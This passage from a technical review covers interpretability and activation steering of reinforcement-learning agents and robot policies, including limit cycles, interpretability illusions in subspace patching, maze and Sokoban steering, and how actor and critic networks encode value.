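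A loop in recorded activity could be fragile, or a mere echo of repeated observations. To test for stability, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, with a tiny change to its state in the second run, and measured the distance δ between the two runs at every step. They then averaged the logarithm of its growth:

λ = average of ln(δ_next / δ_current)

A negative λ means that the two runs converge. If the distance between them shrinks to a hundredth over 1,000 steps, λ is about −0.0046. λ was mostly negative for trained agents in mazes and in the platform game Jumper, and positive for untrained networks. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state of a trained agent, it usually returned to its loop. A loop that attracts nearby states is called a limit cycle.

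Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the agent sees the same *T* observations in every episode, and each step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states in some region by at most *q*, where *q* is below 1. Each episode then multiplies that distance by at most *q* to the power of *T*. With *q* = 0.99 and 50 steps per episode, less than 1% of the original distance remains after ten episodes. All states in the region therefore converge on one repeating path. The explanation fits less well where observations don't repeat. In Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving opponents or fish, disturbed agents took much longer to settle.

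Stability alone doesn't show that a loop guides the agent. Small disturbances would also die out in an untrained network with small enough weights, and most of the stable loops that Li and colleagues produced by replaying observations gave the wrong actions. The match between loops and routes is more informative, with canonical correlations above 0.7 in all ten dimensions measured. In a plot of the first two dimensions for mazes, short routes and their matching loops lay near the centre, while long routes and their loops lay further out. The match also didn't depend on fine details of how they described a route, since the leading correlations stayed above 0.85 in all 12 versions they tried.

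Li and colleagues tested whether these dimensions affect behaviour by transplanting memories in a maze agent. The agent was trained with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the versions that score best. An agent with no memory of a maze typically explored for about 250 steps before settling on its route. They gave such an agent a hidden state from an established loop, either whole or with some of its canonical dimensions replaced by noise.

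| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| No memory | about 250 steps |
| Whole state from the loop | about 50 steps |
| Most strongly correlated dimensions kept, the rest random | about 50 steps |
| Most strongly correlated dimensions random, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The dimensions that best match the routes are therefore enough to transfer the benefit of the memory, and the agent loses that benefit without them. The third row also shows that a large amount of noise doesn't always ruin the memory. However, Li and colleagues ran this test on only one kind of agent, and the table gives only the peaks of the distributions. A harder test would be to transplant these dimensions from a loop for a different route. If the agent set off along that route, that would show that the dimensions specify where to go and don't merely stop it from exploring.

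### Can an edit create the effect it seems to reveal?

An edit can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour may then depend on connections that it doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first number varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

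Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher transplants activity from a run with an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the other run exactly, even though the direction doesn't include the third number. The first number differs between the two runs, and the edit uses that difference to change the second number, which is normally 0.

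Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the missing last word is "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that a transplant along it changes the output as intended. Here the transplant should make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order, and so choose the wrong one. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each transplant removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

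| Transplant | Hidden units of one layer | Shared vector that all layers add to |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Patching the trained direction in the hidden layer had a large effect, although transplanting the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the next weights ignore also eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They don't reject subspace patching altogether, because the direction in the shared vector passed the same check.

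In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check can reject good directions. When they apply it to the third number in the three-number network, only 20% of the effect remains, even though that number carries the signal. They get this figure because they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, the third number keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the check can't identify the misleading direction in this small network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point.

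They also argue that the hidden-layer result is null, because the transplant changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller shifts deserve attention because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer. A part that removes half of the preference can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Training a direction for its effect makes this problem more likely. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that the effects of transplanting perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of transplanting the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. By this reasoning, the 141% in the table is not better evidence than the 124% for the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the whole-state transplant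 as the reference because it involves no training.

### How well the two studies answer this objection

Principal components depend only on the activity, and canonical dimensions only on the activity and the routes, so neither Hawes and Nolan nor Li and colleagues chose directions for their effect on the output. This makes an illusion less likely, especially for high-variance components. In the three-number network, all the variance lies along (1, 0, 1)/√2, so principal component analysis would pick that direction rather than the misleading one. Low-variance components are less protected because a nearly silent direction can make up more of them.

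Li and colleagues also transplanted the whole state. This gave a peak of about 50 steps, the same as keeping only the strongly correlated dimensions, so there is no sign that those dimensions alone have a larger effect than the whole state.

Hawes and Nolan checked whether their clamp had pushed the network into abnormal states. With the sixth component clamped, activity stayed on its usual loop and single units stayed within their usual ranges. Multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1 drove activity far from the loop and cut the reward to 12.8%. These results rule out crude disruption as the cause of the clamp's effect, but not an unusual combination of individually normal values.

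Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example of such a combination. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Clamping only the track agent's first component can similarly move the state off the loop and into the space inside it. Holding both leading components at a point on the loop avoids this, although their values may still not occur naturally with those of the other components. Grant and colleagues add that leaving the natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers.

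Distance from natural activity is also a poor guide to whether an edit works through a model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave language models hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test sentences, then looked for edits that succeeded only because of those pathways. Two common measures of distance at the edited layer never scored above 0.62 at identifying these edits, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they often scored below chance. Activity that stays near the loop is therefore weak evidence that the track agent used its normal mechanism.

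Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They repeated each edit while keeping every later unit within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. If the edit then no longer produced the answer, its effect had depended on abnormal activity. The check worked well when the planted pathway pushed single units out of range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task when the search was barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These rates come from language models and may not carry over to game-playing agents. The same check could be run on a recurrent agent by keeping its units in range for the steps after a clamp or transplant.

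### What a two-dimensional picture leaves out

Clamping the track agent's first two components determines whether it stops, so a plot of them shows a cause of its behaviour. But the plot leaves out the sixth component, without which the agent mostly fails on uncued trials, and the many small signals that correct its location estimate. For an agent moving at familiar speeds, the plot would also look much the same whether or not the agent could cope with unfamiliar ones.

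A plot of the leading components can misrepresent the computation as well as leave out part of it. In Schuessler and colleagues' network with large output weights, activity in the top two components rotated in the same direction for both cues, while the output rotated in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network responds to both cues in the same way.

Adding a third dimension to a plot may not help much. In Li and colleagues' test with random vectors that gave the right actions, only the first three correlations remained. A three-dimensional plot therefore omits the dimensions that best distinguish a trained agent from this random substitute.

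The number of components to keep depends on what the explanation is for. Two are enough to predict whether the track agent will stop when someone clamps its location estimate. Explaining how it earns nearly all the reward requires about 15 components at familiar speeds, and more than 35 if the explanation must also hold at new speeds.

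## Can behaviour be steered along a few directions?

Besides testing what an agent uses, researchers edit its activations to make it do something new. They have steered agents that solve mazes, collect keys or push boxes, and policies that control robot arms.

### A maze agent with two goals

One of the first detailed cases is a PPO agent rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level failed in the same way.

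In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner without looking inside its network. They used about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the two separate. Predictions based on three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese.

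They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that covers the maze, which gives 32,768 activations. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese.

The researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from a second maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice largely, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

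A second measurement is less clear-cut. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the second maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, so about 70% of the effect remained when the location matched. Replacing 11 other random channels changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60% in these two cases. However, the average gives little weight to the forks, where the location of the cheese matters most.

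Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in one cheese channel to +5.5, at the grid position of the square where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They had found the value 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it:

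P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 for a correct move at each step, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. At 0.647, it would do so 1.3% of the time, although it could also make a wrong move and then correct it.

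Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that the agent also tracks the cheese in ways that don't depend on the 11 channels. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the agent's other goal still influenced where it went.

### Subtracting the cheese

The cheese vector uses the whole layer instead of selected channels. If A stands for the layer's activations with the agent at its starting square, the vector and the edit are

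v = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

A′ = A + αv

Mini and colleagues computed *v* once per maze and applied it wherever the agent was. In a test of 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork with α = −1. Its choices did not change with α = +1.

A second vector was the difference between the network's activations on a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and on the original maze. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away, the opposite of the asymmetry found with the cheese vector. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

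A little algebra suggests a reason. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives

A(with cheese) − [A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)] = A(without cheese)

The result is exactly what the network would compute for a real maze without cheese. Adding the corner vector gives the activations for a maze with a path to the corner. The edits that failed produce activations that may not match any maze, such as a cheese signal of double strength. This fits the idea that the later layers respond properly only to states that real images can produce. But the large hand-made edits to the cheese channels also worked, so this can't be the whole explanation.

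### One set of channels for several targets

In the game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. In 2026, researchers at the University of Cape Town studied how a small PPO agent selects its next target in this game. They placed each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and made the agent take the same steps each time. The average activation of each channel rose and fell almost identically for every object, with mean correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. Only the overall level of activation differed, so the same channels serve every target and the level distinguishes the targets.

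This suggested a simple edit, which was to add the same number to every activation in a layer. The edit moves the layer's activations along a single direction, in which all coordinates are equal. The test maze had four arms with one object in each and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. Without an edit, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. With an offset of +4.8 in a late convolutional layer, it collected the green key first 94% of the time. With an offset of −5.8, it collected the red key first 52% of the time.

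The researchers traced the effect to negative activations, which mark the regions the agent still has to visit. These activations return to nearly zero as the agent collects the objects. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. A positive offset makes the layer's activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one. This explanation doesn't account for the negative offset, which makes the agent choose the key it normally collects last.

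In a more direct test, they set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze. The agent went into the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, so the activations seem to mark places rather than kinds of object. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for this.

To check whether the shared channels contained a separate signal for each target, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers, with four times as many features as channels. They found no separate target features. Individual features behaved much like the channels, and one feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value it was set to. Poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain this result, because the autoencoders preserved at least 99% of the agent's performance.

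Most of the successful edits to single channels and features needed values far above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and the large offsets also pushed the network into abnormal states, so these edits may bypass the way the agent normally selects a target. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence because zero is within their normal range, although zeroing a whole region may still produce an unusual combination of activations.

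### Changing a plan in Sokoban

An agent for Sokoban needs more than a target, because one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. To change the plan that their probes had read, Bush and colleagues added a probe's own weight vector for the desired answer to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route at every step, so that the agent would represent the route as unused. They also added the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the agent had to walk the long route, and in the other it had to push a box along it.

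| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, though their success varied widely from one set of vectors to another. Because the agent had only two routes available, an edit that merely disrupts the first can be enough to make it take the second. The clearest evidence that the meaning of the vectors matters comes from boxes in the third layer, where the meaningful vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and random ones 4.1%. Each set of 200 levels contained only 25 distinct designs, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected to make the rest.

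In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that an agent of the same design stores much of its plan in individual channels, which can be read without a probe. For example, a high activation at one square of a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The researchers identified 59 such path channels among the 96 in the agent's three layers. Erasing the state these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

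Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pass the next action to the output layers succeeded most often, at 99.7%, but this controls a single move and reveals little about planning.

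The agent builds its plan with small sets of weights that connect neighbouring squares. One set extends a route forwards from a box, and another extends it backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, as expected.

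### Robot policies trained by imitation

Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into robot movements. They learn by imitating expert demonstrations, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. The other robot policies in this section also learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. Steering these policies shows whether a few directions can control a policy that acts in the physical world, but not whether learning from rewards produces such directions.

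Häon and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights favour words such as "slow" or "up", and held groups of these neurons at a fixed value. In simulation, the arm moved 27.73% further per step on average when they fixed "fast" groups than when they fixed "slow" groups. On a real arm, fixing the "low" group gave the lowest paths, but fixing the "high" group had little effect. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered policy's actions, and the researchers recorded the movements that the steered versions would have commanded. Fixing the "slow" group reduced these movements, but fixing the "fast" group hardly changed them.

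Later work measured whether steered robots complete more tasks. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, recorded successful and failed attempts by the policy π₀.₅ and trained linear classifiers to tell them apart. They then used a classifier's weight vector *v* to change the activations *r* at one position in each of 18 layers:

r′ = r ± α(‖r‖/‖v‖)v

The length of the change is a fraction α of the length of *r*, from 3% to 20% in most of their experiments.

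Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, used a subspace instead of a single direction. For successes and failures separately, they gave each principal direction a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its variance λ:

μ = λ/(λ + c)

Here *c* is a constant that sets how much variance a direction needs to get a high weight. They then combined the two sets of weights to favour directions that vary strongly in successes but not in failures. If the successes and failures have the same principal directions, the combined weight is

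μ_steer = 1 / (1/μ_success + 1/(1 − μ_failure) − 1)

A direction with weights of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure gets a combined weight of 0.82, while one with 0.9 for both gets 0.10. During a new attempt, the method multiplies the activations along each direction by 1 − β + βμ_steer, where μ_steer is the combined weight and β sets the strength. With β = 0.3, activations along a direction with a combined weight of 1 stay the same, and those along a direction with a weight of 0 shrink to 70% of their size.

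The table shows average success rates. Those for the subspace method are from the version that applies the same weights throughout the calculation of each action.

| Policy | Tasks | Method | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 15 simulated, with altered scenes | One direction per layer | 44.4% | 66.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 2 on a real robot | One direction per layer | 18% | 38% |
| Cosmos Policy | 8 simulated | Directions in the last layer | 35.4% | 55.4% |
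| π₀.₅ | 10 long simulated | Subspace | 43% | 76% |
| π₀.₅ | 7 simulated in varied kitchens | Subspace | 40% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 7 simulated in varied kitchens | Subspace | 59% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy | 7 simulated in varied kitchens | Subspace | 32% | 45% |

In Lei and colleagues' 15 simulated tasks, steering in a random direction gave a success rate of 44.0%, about the same as no steering, so the choice of direction mattered. But both groups needed policies that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Lei and colleagues chose simulated tasks that the unsteered π₀.₅ completed about 10% to 85% of the time. For the ten long tasks, Miao and colleagues used an early version of the policy because the fully trained one rarely failed. Steering therefore made existing skills more reliable, but these experiments don't show that it can add a missing one.

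Miao and colleagues found that the directions that distinguish success from failure take up about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions, or roughly ten. They argue that a single direction is not enough, because adding the difference between the average activations in successes and failures raised success on the ten long tasks only from 43% to 47%. However, Lei and colleagues added a similar vector in every layer and raised success from 44.4% to 62.6%. Miao and colleagues' weak result may therefore depend on where and how they applied the vector, not only on the number of directions.

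### Reliability and side effects

An edit is more likely to work when the agent has few alternatives. Zeroing three of the four arms in Heist leaves one obvious place to go, and the Sokoban levels had two routes. The maze edits, which had to attract the agent to any square on the board, only partly worked. A success rate near 100% with two options is not directly comparable to a lower rate with dozens.

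The studies also differ in how well they would detect damage to other skills. Bush and colleagues required the agent to solve the level, so an edit that changed the route but left the level unsolved counted as a failure. In Heist, the agent still navigated well at moderate offsets but more often collected nothing at extreme ones. For some robot tasks in Lei and colleagues' experiments, success rose at moderate strengths and fell at higher ones.

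Häon and colleagues measured speed and height instead of completed tasks. They warn that a group of "slow" neurons can mix slowness from a careful policy with slowness from a stuck arm.

### Transfer to new levels and tasks

The cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but in Mini and colleagues' examples the cheese had to be within about two squares of its original position. This fits their interpretation that the vector makes the agent act as if there were no cheese at one location, rather than removing its general interest in cheese. Steering the agent this way across many mazes would require a different vector for each area where the cheese might be.

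The Sokoban vectors transfer much better. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary levels and used the vectors in specially designed ones. The network applies the same weights at every square, so a vector that represents "push right" in one place should represent the same thing elsewhere. The complete edit still involves many numbers, since each layer has 32 activations for each of 64 squares. They also had to choose which squares to change.

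For robots, whether a direction transfers seems to depend on why the policy fails. Lei and colleagues took the direction from one version of a task, putting a bowl on a plate, and applied it to another version with the objects rearranged. Success rose from 62% to 86%. In both versions, the robot often failed by grasping the bowl badly. They also transferred a direction between two versions of a task with a can of alphabet soup, and success fell from 59% without steering to 46%. The robot had confused the soup with butter in one version and with salad dressing in the other.

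Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. The more the failure directions of two tasks overlapped, the more steering for one tended to help with the other, while overlap between the success directions made no measurable difference. But the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.49 in two sets of tasks, so overlap accounts for about 9% and 24% of the variation in the gains. They also report a gain of 80 percentage points on a task that the unsteered policy completed 60% of the time in their main experiment. The largest possible gain from that baseline is 40 points, so the transfer results are not directly comparable with the main ones.

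### Predicting an effect before trying it

A different channel, in the maze agent's last convolutional layer, was strongly active when the way to the cheese led upwards, but in unfamiliar mazes it was often active for the way up to the corner instead. The agent rarely needs to go up when the cheese is at the bottom right, so one researcher predicted that deleting the channel would help in those mazes. In 1,000 such mazes, deleting it raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

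In Heist, the researchers found the offsets by testing a range of values, and they say it is hard to predict which value will select which object. The red key required a large negative offset in one layer, but an offset of +0.30 in an earlier layer selected it 75% of the time.

The most surprising reversals occur in robots, where Lei and colleagues ended up adding a classifier vector that points towards failure, rather than subtracting it, in 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and in both real ones. In one of those simulated tasks, success rose from 39% to 90%. They suggest that the vector tracks some quantity that a robot can have too much or too little of. If adding it made the arm move faster, for example, that would help a robot that fails because it is too slow but hurt one that fails because it is too fast.

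Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also found a reversal. They named the features of a sparse autoencoder with a fixed rule, checked the names on new attempts, and then held single features at high values. In the policy OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 kinds of motion, in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before the edit. In π₀.₅, the same kind of edit moved the arm the opposite way. Holding a feature that was normally active just before the arm moved in one direction at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature's name predicted when it would be active and which axis it would affect, but not which way the arm would move.

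Before steering, Miao and colleagues computed how much the success and failure subspaces overlapped. This overlap had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement from steering. It can therefore help identify tasks where steering is worth trying, but it doesn't predict what the robot will do differently.

### A handle on behaviour and an explanation of it

A direction can be used for steering if changing it reliably changes behaviour in a useful way. Explaining a direction requires identifying what it represents, how the network computes it and how later layers use it. Lei and colleagues' vectors work well for steering, but the right sign varies from task to task, which shows how much about them remains unexplained. The three distances in the maze agent's case help predict whether the agent will go to the cheese, but they don't show which activations to change.

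Taufeeque and colleagues found that certain weights in a Sokoban-playing agent extend a route from square to square, so they reasoned that strengthening these weights should keep longer routes stable. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. This result covers only one level, but the edit followed from an account of how the agent plans and did not need a new set of examples. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other agents trained from different random starting points.

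Even a named feature with a strong effect may not explain a particular failure. Ahmed and colleagues monitored their named features while robots worked and had a language model write a short diagnosis of each failure from that record. The features detected failures about as well as the full set of activations, but the diagnoses gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, partly because the list of names didn't cover enough stages of the task. A record might show that the policy chose to close the gripper and never represented a successful grasp, without showing whether it had located the bowl incorrectly.

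## If value can be read from an agent, does it explain the agent's choices?

Value is often one of the easier quantities to read from an agent, but higher expected reward can explain a choice only if the agent's design lets value influence its actions.

### What the value output does in each design

A deep Q-network takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its values explain its choices, but only through the differences between actions. Suppose the network gives "left" a value of 20.3 and "right" 20.1. A direction in the features that raises both values by 5 may account for most of the variation in value from screen to screen, but editing the features along it would not change any choice. The choice depends on the gap of 0.2, which may come from quite different directions.

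A trained PPO agent, by contrast, acts without using its value output. Even a perfect critic's output would not identify the better action, because it estimates the value of the state, not of each action. Suppose one of two actions leads to a return of 10 and the other to 0, and the actor picks the better one 90% of the time. The correct value for the state is 9, whichever action is better. The actor still picks the worse action on one visit in ten, on average, despite the state's high value.

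AlphaZero lies between these designs. Its policy head guides which moves its search explores, and its value head scores the positions the search reaches, so value affects the choice of move through the search. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, tested whether the two heads agree. The training loss penalises each head's errors separately and has no term that requires the heads to be consistent. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero played optimally with search, but in some positions the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. According to *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), the policy network plays suboptimally without search, so good play with search can hide errors in both heads.

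To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues converted the values of the positions after each legal move into move probabilities. They computed the KL divergence between AlphaZero's own move probabilities and these value-based ones, which is zero if the two match and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 1.41 in about 10,000 endgames of 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, which they had selected for large value errors. A training method that sometimes made the program choose moves by value reduced it to 0.33. However, the divergence also rises when a program settles on one of several equally good moves. With four such moves, it is ln 4, or about 1.39, even if all the program's values are correct.

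### An actor that walks past the highest value

The CoinRun agent that ignored a relocated coin shows a clear mismatch between actor and critic. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with PPO and compared the critic's outputs on 950 images from different parts of the levels. The outputs were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference.

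They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. An agent that sought the highest-value states would have stopped just before the wall or come back.

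During training, moving right led to the coin, where the level ended, so "move right" and "get to the end wall" fitted the training levels equally well. The actor's behaviour came to match the first, and the critic's output came to match the second. Explaining this agent's actions by its value output would therefore work on ordinary levels but not on this one.

### What separate actors and critics encode

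*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO agents that used one shared encoder with agents that used separate encoders for the actor and the critic, on the 16 Procgen games. The researchers measured how much knowing the encoders' features reduces uncertainty about each of several other quantities (their mutual information). The table shows how the separate encoders differed from the shared one.

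| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features became more informative about actions, and the critic's about value and how the situation develops. Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line and gets a reward for each correct decision. If the agent always decides correctly, a state's value depends on how many parts are left but not on whether the current part is defective. With a reward of 1 per part, no discounting and five parts left, the value is 5 either way. The critic's features therefore need to encode only the number of parts left, and the actor's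 only whether the current part is defective. An actor given only the number of parts left could do no better than reject every part, since accepting a defective one ends the episode.

The rise in the actor's information about value is surprising, because a separate actor has no value head and the critic's loss does not train its encoder. The critic influences this actor only through the advantage estimates used in training. Garcin and colleagues found that agents with a separate critic collected observations that were more informative about value. The separate actor's features kept about 90% of that information, close to the 89% kept by a shared encoder. A probe can therefore find value in an actor because value is visible on the screen, whether or not the actor uses it. When the actor's encoder in PPG, a variant of PPO with an additional training phase, was also trained to predict how the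 situation would change, it generally held less information about value, and play tended to improve.

A shared encoder can therefore serve both heads with one small subspace even if value and policy have nothing in common. For the assembly line, the encoder would need only two numbers: how many parts are left, which only the value head would use, and whether the current part is defective, which only the policy head would use. A researcher could read value perfectly from this two-dimensional subspace, but changing the number of parts left would not change any decision. So a bottleneck shared by both heads, like Todorov and Sabatelli's, doesn't show that the policy depends on value.

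With linear heads, one can measure the overlap directly as the share of the value direction's squared length that lies in the subspace the policy head uses. For 512 features and four actions, a random direction would have a share of about 3/512, or 0.6%. A share near 100% would mean that almost any edit along the value direction also changes the action scores. The percentages in the table don't measure this overlap, since mutual information doesn't count directions.

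### A test on language-model agents

Language models can also act as agents by reading a description of the situation and writing an action. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents choose badly because they lack information about the value of their options or because they fail to use it. They studied the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

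In the first task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but each prompt lists everything it has seen so far. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 13% of the 1,400 maps, Qwen2.5-32B on 58% and GPT-OSS-20B on 55%. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between two actions at some point in 81% of its episodes. In the other task, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request, and the purchase earns a reward between 0 and 1.

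Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move on the grid as minus the number of steps that would be left to the goal after it, treating unseen squares as free. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. For WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on each of several products by letting the model finish the task 40 times after the click and averaging the rewards. A second probe used the difference between two products' activations to predict which click had the higher average reward.

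They compared the probes with simple rules. On the grid, the rule was Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores obstacles. Where an obstacle required a detour, this rule failed, but the probe still ranked the moves correctly. For WebShop, the rule scored how much the wording of the request and the product overlapped. This was already a strong baseline, and the probe ranked about 80% of pairs correctly.

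The next table shows how often the model's choice and the probe's were right.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
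| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. The grid results look especially one-sided because the probe is at least 98% accurate. A route-finding program would give the same pattern without showing anything about the model. The important question is whether the model or the probe computed the values. A linear probe can do little route-finding, which suggests that the model did much of the computation. But the grid is small, and the prompt states which neighbouring squares are blocked. A linear probe trained on the map itself would be a harder baseline to beat than Manhattan distance.

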